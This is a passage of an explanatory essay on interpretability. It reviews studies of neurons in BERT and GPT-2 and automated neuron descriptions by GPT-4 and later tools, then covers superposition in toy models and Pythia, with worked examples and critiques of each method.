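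This is the strongest outside evidence against the idea that newer designs are easier to read, but the two studies didn't measure the same thing. Cammarata's figure is for the last layer of a network about the size of InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 units at random from layers throughout a network about thirteen times as large. Those layers included the points where residual connections add their results to the running total. There is less reason to expect a single coordinate to have its own meaning at those points, as in a transformer's residual stream.

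Zimmermann and colleagues also anticipated Cammarata's main argument. They granted that the networks might already be interpretable and researchers might just lack the right method to explain them, but replied that they had used the two best and most widely used methods available. Cammarata's improved images are in effect a third method, so repeating the experiment with them would be a natural test.

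Other cases suggest that residual connections aren't enough to make every neuron easy to interpret. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in the next-to-last layer of ResNet50, a network with residual connections. One responded to lipstick and wild boars, another to hedge mazes and toy terriers, and a third to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. The third neuron may respond to both clocks and locks because they have round dials, but its response to the birds is hard to explain. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such neurons are.

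Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) also found curve detectors in InceptionV1 that are not visible in single neurons and that fill gaps in the set of angles. It split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts as well. Cammarata is suspicious of Gorton's tool, the sparse autoencoder. According to 高, he found that its features respond to several times as broad a range of inputs as the original neurons do.

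Cammarata presents the essay as a "working hypothesis". *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. His objection is mainly to how the essay portrays the whole field, and a network could have readable neurons even if most of its workings remained unknown.

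An outside test followed in November, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) covered only language models. Testing the vision results shouldn't be very expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running their experiment on all of InceptionV1's roughly seven thousand units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000.

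## Explaining neurons from their strongest examples: BERT and GPT-2

Most interpretations of image neurons began with the examples that activated them most strongly, and researchers tried the same method on language models. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this method could give a clear interpretation of a neuron that changed completely with the choice of text. Their main example is neuron 221 in BERT.

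| Dataset | Sentences | Top examples for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test | 58,645 | Sentences that open with a date, such as 15 September 1940 |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Someone taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie |

Someone who saw only the Quora questions would have had no reason to doubt that this neuron responds to song meanings. To find out how common the problem was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added 203,736 random passages from Wikipedia, picked neurons at random and showed annotators ten sentences at a time. Each set was either a neuron's top ten, the ten sentences furthest along a random direction, or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they were top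 examples or random ones.

| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

So the patterns weren't just due to chance, but random directions showed them as often as neurons did, much as Szegedy and colleagues had claimed for image networks. Each neuron also showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets, but that average comes from little data. The paper reports 25 neurons, but the sets from the four datasets also add up to 25, so either the annotators saw each neuron on only one dataset or there were fewer than 25 neurons.

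### Why the patterns changed

Part of the explanation is that BERT represents the four kinds of text differently. A simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from, using BERT's numbers alone. BERT also gives similar sentences similar numbers. This is like a map with Quora in the west and Wikipedia in the east, where the far north of Quora holds questions about songs and the far north of Wikipedia holds dated events. The northernmost sentences in each region are similar to one another, but "north" doesn't mean songs or dates.

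Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this by comparing the distances among a neuron's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. If the map picture is right, the two sets of distances should be similar where annotators had found a pattern. They did overlap more in those cases, at 0.026 against 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both figures are low, so the result supports the picture only modestly.

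The annotators' imagination also contributed to the illusion. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets. A few odd sentences also came up repeatedly. One, a Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, was a top example for 56 neurons. But the illusion remained when the researchers left out the most unusual 10 per cent of sentences.

Some neurons did have a weaker kind of stable meaning. The researchers sorted each dataset into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. On Quora, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. About 28 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall on Quora, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent did so in all four datasets, still far more than expected by chance. Because these are tendencies across hundreds of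 thousands of sentences, a list of ten sentences would rarely show them.

The result is weaker evidence about MLP neurons than readers might expect from the title. Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT produces for a whole sentence after its last layer. No nonlinearity acts on these coordinates one at a time, so the rotation argument gives little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. BERT's MLP neurons might be more meaningful, but the warning about datasets applies to them too.

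One remedy is to search more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a collection of many kinds of writing, and studied neurons that make one specific next token more likely. These neurons' top examples came from at least two parts of the collection, which makes any pattern they share more convincing. The paper acknowledges that researchers could still misinterpret a neuron if it fired most strongly in only one kind of text.

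### GPT-4 describes 307,200 neurons

A person needs a few minutes to read ten sentences for one neuron, which is too slow for explaining every neuron in a language model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), then at OpenAI, used GPT-4 instead. The idea came from Nick Cammarata, who had helped interpret InceptionV1's neurons by hand. The team applied it to GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each.

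In the first step, GPT-4 summed up in a phrase what a neuron responds to. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 and gave GPT-4 the five that contained the neuron's highest activations. Each token in these excerpts had the neuron's activation next to it.

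In the second step, GPT-4 played the part of the neuron. It received the description and some new excerpts, without the real activations, and predicted an activation between 0 and 10 for every token. The third step compared the predictions with the truth:

score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, where *a* is the real activation at a token, *p* is the predicted activation, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

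Suppose a neuron fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't", and GPT-4 describes it as a neuron for the word "stop".

| | Please | don't | stop | until | the | next | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The numerator is 71.4 and the denominator is 110.7, so the score is 0.65. If the sentence had ended before the second "stop", the same description would have scored 1.

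Bills and colleagues also had a stricter score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, describe. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 is running and measures how much GPT-2's output changes:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations / change with the neuron's average)

If substituting the predicted activations changes the output by 0.02 and substituting a constant average changes it by 0.05, the score is 0.6. This score gives more weight to the tokens where the neuron matters, but it takes a lot of computation. The team mostly used the correlation after finding that the two scores agreed reasonably well. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, in case GPT-4 was predicting activations from wording that meant nothing to a human reader.

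Most of the scores were low. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average as 0.151. For 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent, the description captured more than half of the variance in activation, equivalent to a score above about 0.71. OpenAI's short announcement, which has the same title as the paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, most of them "not very interesting".

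The 1,000 best-described neurons were mostly in GPT-2's early layers. When Bills and colleagues applied the method to larger models, the scores fell sharply. OpenAI suggests the scores may have fallen because later layers are harder to explain. If that trend continued, the method would work worst on the largest models, which are the ones people most want to understand.

A neuron can score low for several reasons, so the 1.7 per cent often quoted as the share of readable neurons in GPT-2 may be too low. The neuron may respond to unrelated things, so that no short description fits it. GPT-4 may have missed a simple description that fits. Or the neuron may be better explained by what it adds to the residual stream than by what activates it, as with GPT-2's entropy neurons.

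### Testing the best descriptions

Even the high scores are less reassuring than they look. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) directly tested the descriptions of 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored 0.8 or more. Christopher Potts, a co-author, later criticised Cammarata's essay on readable networks.

For each description, they asked another OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, to list twenty words or phrases that fit it, put each into a sentence and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for places where the neuron did fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether those fitted the description. This gave two figures:

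precision = cases that fit the description and make the neuron fire / all cases that fit the description

recall = cases that fit the description and make the neuron fire / all cases that make the neuron fire

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so on average a neuron did not fire on more than a third of the things its description covered, and half of the things that made it fire were not in its description. A neuron for "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. A neuron for colours fired for violet and pink but not magenta, and it also fired in a sentence about a woman who opened a bakery.

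Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. Even a faint response to "Thursday" would have counted in the description's favour, so a precision of 0.64 is a serious failure. The threshold is harsh for recall, though, because GPT-4 had seen only each neuron's strongest activations, and some of the unexplained cases may be faint ones that its description was never meant to cover.

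The descriptions could score so well and still fail because of how OpenAI chose the text for scoring. Each score came from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. In the example above, the strongest activations would all come from "don't stop" and "won't stop". If one excerpt in a thousand contained another use of "stop", five random excerpts would include one only about 0.5 per cent of the time. The description "stop" would therefore nearly always score close to 1, even though it wrongly predicts that the neuron activates on phrases like "bus stop".

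Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's team, found a real "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2 and was the first to notice that the descriptions were too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses a similar example to argue that this kind of scoring favours broad descriptions, because it rewards a description for covering text that activates a unit but rarely penalises it for also covering text that doesn't.

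Vague wording was another problem. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. Another neuron's description was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and Huang and colleagues ask whether that includes the question mark. There is no author who could clarify what the descriptions mean. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium than English.

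### What the neurons do

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 uses the neurons for the concepts in their descriptions. They explain the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". They would run a second prompt with the year 2000, record the activation of a neuron supposed to represent years, and substitute it for the neuron's activation in the first run. If GPT-2 uses the neuron to represent the year, it should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

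They tried swapping one neuron in tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital, but never found a task in which the swap changed the answer in the expected way. That alone would be weak evidence, since other neurons may carry the same information.

The researchers therefore also swapped groups of neurons, which they chose at random, by GPT-4's descriptions, or by measuring directly how closely the neurons' activations followed the relevant words. Neurons whose descriptions mentioned the right concept did about as well as random ones on every task except numbers. Those chosen by direct measurement did much better. In the first layer, the top fifth by this measure, about 1,300 neurons, accounted for 80 per cent of the whole layer's effect. So GPT-2 does have neurons that carry these concepts, though many more than one for each,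 and GPT-4's descriptions were a poor guide to where they are.

A description could also be accurate about when a neuron fires but miss its purpose. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might cause the rest of the network to capitalize the next word or might help to count sentences. The same text would activate it in both cases. Swapping such a neuron in a task about something else would have no effect, whatever its description.

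Some evidence suggests that looking at a unit's effects fills part of this gap. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* scores a description by how changing the unit affects the model's output, and reports that this explains units that existing methods miss. Those units were sparse autoencoder features, so the result may not carry over to neurons, although other researchers have since interpreted neurons in Llama from their effects.

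### Training a better describer

If GPT-4 was simply bad at the task, better instructions might have helped. Lee and colleagues thought its input was hard to read because a number followed every word, so they tried showing the plain text with a list of the words that activated the neuron most. With GPT-3.5 writing the descriptions, the average score rose from 0.172 to 0.212, but with GPT-4 it stayed at 0.174, so the layout of the prompt was not what held GPT-4 back.

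Five of the authors also rated GPT-4's descriptions by comparing them with each neuron's activations, without knowing which prompt had produced them. The neurons had all scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, and the average ratings were between 4.3 and 4.4 out of 5. On a similar sample, GPT-4's descriptions scored only about 0.23 when GPT-3.5 used them to predict the activations. Some of the gap must come from the weaker predictor, but a description can evidently seem right to someone looking at the examples and still be of little use for predicting new ones.

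Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, trained models for both jobs. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons. Because these neurons are gated, the researchers described positive and negative activations separately. One neuron's lowest activations came from mentions of places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and its highest came from phrases such as "east coast" and the "Eastern Sierra".

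For each pole, a describer wrote many candidate descriptions. A second model, trained to predict activations, scored every candidate on 20 new excerpts with high activations and 5 random ones, and the researchers kept the best. They then trained the describer on these descriptions so that it needed fewer attempts. Describing the whole model cost about $21,000, or less than five cents a neuron.

A single attempt to describe a neuron can miss what its top examples have in common. For one neuron in the last layer, these include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian passage about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. A candidate description about stability and reliability scored 0.08. Another, that the neuron fires on word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", including the same sound in Russian letters, scored 0.86. A reader who looked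 only at the subjects of the four texts would have called the neuron polysemantic.

On 100 random neurons, the trained describer averaged 0.61, while the best of four human experts averaged 0.55. This expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and could revise a description after seeing its score. In 2023, GPT-4 had still done worse than people at this task.

The gap between Llama's average of 0.61 and GPT-2's 0.151 doesn't measure how much more readable Llama's neurons are, because the two studies used different models, text and proportions of top and random excerpts. The scores also depend heavily on the predictor. When Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions with a Llama model that had no special training, the average fell from 0.61 to 0.38, and the expert's from 0.55 to 0.34. They warn that a trained predictor may learn associations between descriptions and activations that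 a person wouldn't recognise. The ranking of the two describers, which was the same with both predictors, is therefore more trustworthy than either score.

The scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, so the rule that later neurons are harder to describe doesn't hold for this model. The scores still came almost entirely from strong activations. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text with nothing biblical in it, which suggests their descriptions have the same problem with precision as GPT-4's. By 2026, researchers were using AI agents that can write test sentences and check a description before settling on it.

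### Splitting a description into several

Both OpenAI and Transluce gave each neuron, or each pole, a single description. For a polysemantic neuron, that description must either name only one meaning or be vague enough to cover them all. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets a neuron have several descriptions. One model lists everything that a neuron's top examples might have in common. A second model breaks this list into single statements, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". A program groups statements with similar meanings and picks one from each group. A model then rewrites each chosen statement up to five times, guided by how well the earlier versions predicted the neuron's activations.

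They applied this to four layers in each of three models. Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 5 groups per neuron, and the smaller Gemma and Qwen models averaged 2 to 2.5. Rewriting raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in an early layer of Llama.

The program groups statements about the neuron, not the texts that activate it, so the five groups may not be five separate meanings. The describer has instructions to keep every plausible cue, so even a neuron with one meaning may get several groups. One Llama neuron has six final descriptions, including the symbol "#" at the start of a comment in code, the beginning of a comment line, and unfinished code. All six concern programming, and the first two are nearly the same.

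Another neuron responds to Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Pullman and Orono. Transluce's method gave it a single, fairly precise description, as a neuron for particular American cities, often in connection with a university. NeuronScope gives it three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. The third is almost certainly too broad, and the first is one case of the second.

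Liu and colleagues also studied only the 200 neurons in each layer that fire most often, and these may be less specific than the rest. They compare their method only with a version that leaves out the rewriting, so they show that rewriting helps but not that splitting does. NeuronScope is a reasonable way to describe a neuron that really is mixed, but not to find out how many neurons are mixed.

The best evidence of mixing in this line of work comes from an experiment by Bills and colleagues. They started with a random direction in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, had GPT-4 describe it and predict its activations, and then adjusted the direction's weights to bring its real activations closer to the predictions. After several rounds, the directions scored an average of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in the same layer. GPT-4 described both, so its weakness can't be the only reason the neurons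 scored so badly. The comparison is uneven, though, because the procedure adjusted each direction to fit its description but left the neurons unchanged. The experiment shows that layer 10 contains directions GPT-4 can describe well, but not that GPT-2 uses them.

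## Superposition: how four neurons can carry six features

A network can in principle store more features than it has neurons, whatever the neuron for cat faces and car fronts turns out to detect. For example, a layer with four neurons can represent six features if each feature switches on a different pair of neurons.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
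| Law | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseball | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recipes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chemistry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Poetry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 fires on French, law and baseball, so anyone who read its top examples would call it polysemantic, and the other three neurons are just as mixed. Yet the next layer can tell the six features apart. For each feature, it adds the activations of the two neurons and subtracts 1:

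reading for neurons a and b = ReLU(hₐ + h_b − 1)

For a French text about none of the other subjects, the activations are (1, 1, 0, 0), and all six readings are correct. The reading for French is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Law shares one neuron with French, so its reading is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Poetry shares none, so its sum is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

The code fails on French poetry. The French and poetry features are both active, so the activations are (1, 1, 1, 1) and all six features read 1. A better readout wouldn't help, because a legal text about chemistry and a baseball player's recipe both produce the same four numbers. The code does a little better on a French legal text. The activations are (2, 1, 1, 0), so French and law both read 2 instead of 1, and baseball and recipes falsely read 1.

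The code is therefore useful only if features are rare. If each of the six features is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, only about 0.15 per cent of inputs contain two or more. If each is active on 30 per cent, that share rises to 58 per cent. Assigning one feature to each of the four neurons would prevent any confusion between features, but would leave the other two unrepresented.

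Reading the features back requires the ReLU. French plus poetry gives the same activations as law plus chemistry, so any readout that only multiplies and adds must give the same total for both pairs. It therefore can't return 1 for French alone and 0 for each of the other three. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the general point that features stored as a sum of directions may still be impossible to read back linearly.

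### Training a network to pack features

That code was made by hand, and training might never find one like it. In their 2022 paper on toy models, Elhage and colleagues built the simplest network that could. It receives a list *x* of *n* features, compresses it into a shorter list *h* of *m* numbers, and tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature. The matrix *WᵀW* contains the overlap between every pair of directions, so it shows how much each feature leaks into the reading of every other. Researchers call this leakage *interference*.

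Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so Elhage and colleagues made up the data. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises a weighted error:

loss = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The sum runs over all features and inputs, and *Iᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*. An error on a feature of importance 1 adds ten times as much to the sum as the same error on a feature of importance 0.1. In a language model, importance would roughly correspond to how much a feature helps predict the next token.

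Without the ReLU, the network stores only the *m* most important features, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, it does the same if the features are always active, but starts to store extra ones when they are sparse. In one experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The least important features were the first to share a dimension, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. As the features became sparser, the more important ones shared dimensions too.

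The ReLU makes this possible because it sets negative readings to zero. When a single feature is active, leakage that pushes another reading below zero causes no error. A negative bias can also remove small positive leakage by pushing it below zero, but it lowers the correct reading too.

### When packing pays

The trade-off is easiest to see with two features and one number to store them in. Elhage and colleagues let the features vary between 0 and 1, but the arithmetic is simpler if each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Suppose both are equally important and occur independently.

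The network can keep the first feature and drop the second. Its best guess for the missing feature is then always *p*, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). Or it can pack both features into one number:

h = x₁ − x₂

The network estimates the first feature as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). Both estimates are correct when at most one feature is active. When both are active, they cancel, so *h* is 0 and the network outputs 0 for both. This happens with probability p² and gives a loss of 1 for each feature, so the average loss is 2p².

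| Probability of each feature | Cost of packing both | Cost of keeping one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0475 |
| 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two errors are equal when 2p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/3. For features that occur a twentieth of the time, packing produces less than a ninth as much error as the alternative.

A less important feature has to be rarer before packing it is worthwhile, because it interferes with the more important one. If the second feature matters only a tenth as much as the first, packing gives a loss of 1.1p² and dropping it gives a loss of 0.1p(1 − p). These are equal at p = 1/12, so the threshold is about 8 per cent.

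As *p* falls past the threshold, the two losses cross and the best weights jump from (1, 0) to (1, −1), with nothing in between. Elhage and colleagues saw the same abrupt change in trained networks. They varied the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second, trained ten networks at each setting, and found fairly sharp boundaries between ignoring the second feature, storing it in superposition with the first, and giving it the whole dimension. They call this a phase change, by analogy with water turning to ice. They also find it somewhat hopeful, because there may be conditions in which a network has no superposition. In the toy networks, penalizing the hidden activations removed superposition but increased the loss.

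### Five features in a plane

With two dimensions and five equally important features, each active 5 per cent of the time, the trained network arranges the five directions as a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1 and one feature is active at full strength, the reading is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the two features on the far side. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero.

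Suppose the network then multiplied every overlap by 1.45 and subtracted 0.45. The right feature would read 1 and its neighbours 0, so the network would recover any single feature exactly, as the four-neuron code does. That works only for features that are fully on or off. A feature at half strength would read 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained networks have a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions, which is a compromise.

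To measure how much room a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues divide the squared length of its direction by its total overlap with all features, including itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here *Ŵᵢ* is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over every feature *j*. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Each feature in an opposite pair scores 1/2, and each feature in the pentagon scores 2/5. When the researchers put 400 features into 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few fractions, which correspond to triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. They suspect that some of this geometry is peculiar to the toy model.

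Real features aren't independent, and this affects how a network arranges them. The toy networks tended to put features that never occur together in opposite directions, where they don't interfere with each other. They put features that often occur together at right angles if there was room, and close together if there wasn't. With even less room, they merged two such features into a single direction.

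The toy networks used both superposition and grouping of related features, depending on how sparse and how closely related the features were. This complicates the dispute over InceptionV1, in which Cammarata argues that small networks group related things as an alternative to superposition.

### Computing with packed features

The network described so far has no neurons in the strict sense, since one could rotate *h* and get the same output. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer. In a network with ten features and five neurons, neurons then lined up with features. When features were common, each neuron represented one. As features became rarer, neurons began to represent several, and some networks contained both single-feature and multi-feature neurons.

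The task was a poor test of neurons, though. Copying a list doesn't require a ReLU in the middle, and training tended to push the hidden values above zero, where the ReLU does nothing. The next task did require one. The network had to output the absolute value of each feature, which could now be negative:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

This takes two neurons for each feature, one for positive values and one for negative values. With three features and six neurons, training produced exactly that solution. With 100 features and 40 neurons, that solution could cover only 20 features, but when the features were sparse enough, the network handled more by using mixed neurons. So training can produce networks that compute with packed features as well as store them.

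In one trick the researchers worked out, two features share a neuron unequally. The neuron's activation is ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), and the output layer multiplies it by ½ for the first feature and by 2 for the second. If only the second feature is active, at −1, the activation is ½. The second output is correctly 1, and the first is off by only ¼. If only the first feature is active, at 1, the activation is 2. The first output is correctly 1, but the second is 4 when it should be 0. To correct this, another neuron pushes the second output far below zero whenever the first feature is positive, and the final ReLU sets it to 0.

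Many mixed neurons in these networks had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Nearly all their top examples would contain the main feature, and the other features would show up only at weaker activations. Researchers have seen the same pattern in real networks, as with the CLIP neuron that responded most strongly to Ghana but more often to ethnicity. This similarity suggests that superposition may explain such neurons, but recursive generalization could also produce the pattern if the first trigger stays the strongest.

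Clear examples of computation in superposition remain scarce. *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* builds one by hand, a network that recognises valid pairs of first names and surnames. A toy model published in 2025, which seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, is probably not an example. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's advantage to an accidental mixing of inputs in the noisy residual stream. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

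### Word pairs and French in Pythia

The toy results do not show whether language models work this way. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Gurnee also led the 2024 study of universal neurons in GPT-2.

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as "this text is French", from a network's activations. A sparse probe may use at most *k* neurons. Setting *k* = 1 finds the single neuron that best predicts the label, and raising *k* shows whether a small group does better. They applied the method to more than 100 features, from parts of speech to the occupations of famous people.

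Some features had their own neuron. One neuron fired almost only in French text, and another fired on the word "return" in Go programs but not in other programming languages. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, ablating the French neuron raised the loss on French by 8 per cent on average and hardly affected other text. In the largest, with about 524,000 neurons, ablating a French neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2 per cent.

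Gurnee and colleagues say that the French neuron seems monosemantic but that this is very hard to prove. It also fires on French names in other languages, which most people would accept, but a rare second trigger would be easy to miss among billions of tokens. They also show that good test results can be misleading. One neuron distinguished the titles of scientific papers from random tokens almost perfectly, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which are too rare to show up much in a random sample.

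They found something different in early layers, where they probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts mean something else when they appear separately. For each compound, many neurons separated it almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of the two words. But on a much larger body of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One that fired on "prime factors" also fired on "International Coven", and 16 of its top 20 examples in a collection of 10 billion tokens were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

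No single neuron could identify "social security", but Gurnee and colleagues could do it by adding the activations of three neurons from the same layer. All three fire on the phrase, and each also fires on other things, sometimes more strongly. In the sum, "social security" stood out from nearly everything else. This works like the four-neuron code. Suppose each neuron gives 3 for "social security" and up to 6 for something else. A 6 from one neuron is ambiguous, but the other triggers differ from neuron to neuron, so only "social security" brings the total to 9.

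Word pairs suit this kind of code unusually well. Exactly one pair of tokens ends at any position in a text, so two word-pair features can never be active together and can't collide as the features in the French poetry example did. There are also far more common pairs than neurons. The French feature, by contrast, stays active for whole documents, alongside many other features, and affects every prediction. Interference would do a lot of damage, so a dedicated neuron is worth having.

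The weights also fit this account. A neuron that must ignore partial matches needs large input weights and a strongly negative bias, which sets a threshold like the −1 in the four-neuron code. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in about the first quarter of the layers.

A probe can find a combination that the network never uses, and adding three neurons by hand doesn't show that a later layer adds them. A feature that needs several neurons isn't necessarily in superposition either. A model might represent "living female footballer" with separate neurons for living people, women and football, each responding to only one of these features. That wouldn't explain neurons that fire on "social security" and a long list of unrelated phrases. Those neurons are good evidence that early MLP layers in small models represent word pairs in superposition, but they don't show how much superposition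 there is in the later layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found the neurons for languages.

The amount of superposition may also depend on a model's design. Elhage and colleagues predicted less of it in mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks for each token. In an ordinary model, a neuron uses the same computation whether or not it fires, so a neuron for a single rare feature mostly wastes computation, and it is more efficient for features to share neurons. If idle neurons use almost no computation, there is less reason to share them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose neurons Tigges and colleagues studied, is a mixture-of-experts model. Readable neurons there would therefore be weaker evidence against superposition than readable neurons in an ordinary model of the same quality.

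### Other ways to get a mixed neuron

If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must be mixed, but the reverse doesn't follow. Lawrence Chan's *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons can look mixed without superposition.

One is that the features are few enough to fit but don't line up with the neurons. Chan's example is a network that multiplies two numbers. The natural way to do this with ReLU neurons is to use an identity:

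xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

Neurons that approximate the first square fire when either *x* or *y* is large. They look polysemantic, even though the problem has only two features and the network may have plenty of neurons. A suitable rotation would separate the features here, but no rotation can separate features in superposition, because there are more features than axes.

The nonlinearity encourages features to line up with neurons, but Chan points out that this effect is weak for rare features. Misalignment causes errors mainly when two features are active at once, which rarely happens with rare features. This is also why a network can represent more rare features than it has neurons with few errors.

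A second possibility is that the network doesn't represent features as directions at all. Chan thought in 2024 that most of a network's behaviour probably fits the idea that features are directions. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. Hewitt learned a single vector that, when added to a language model's activations, steered it towards four different tasks depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but together steered towards an unrelated one. If a vector's meaning can change with its strength, counting directions won't give the number of features. But Hewitt trained these vectors to have odd effects, so they are better evidence of what a model can do with a direction than of how it ordinarily represents things.

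Chan's last route is memorisation by something like a lookup table. Mathematicians can build networks that store data in the individual binary digits of their weights, so that no neuron or direction means anything by itself. These networks need implausibly precise weights, and Chan doubts that training would produce them.

The observer may also miss what the triggers have in common, such as that "knight", "bishop" and "castle" are all chess pieces. A reader of Chan's essay gives the example of a direction that represents the entropy of a physical system. Activation along it would rise when the system warms up and also when two gases mix.

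Lecomte and colleagues proposed in 2023 that some mixing is an accident of the starting weights. Before training, each feature activates some neuron slightly more than the others, and training can widen that difference until the neuron represents the feature. Two features sometimes start with the same neuron, even when there are neurons to spare. Suppose 100 features are each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will share one.

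Training the same network from several random starts could help to separate accidents from superposition. If features share a neuron by accident, the pairings should change at random from one copy to the next. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the relations between features strongly influenced which ones shared neurons, so under superposition, features that rarely occur together should share one more often than chance.

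Chan still thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of the mixing, and he had no demonstration of the alternatives in a real model. He also doubts that misaligned features could explain the most obvious cases, where a language model neuron responds strongly to unrelated things.

### Packing in the stream but not in the neurons

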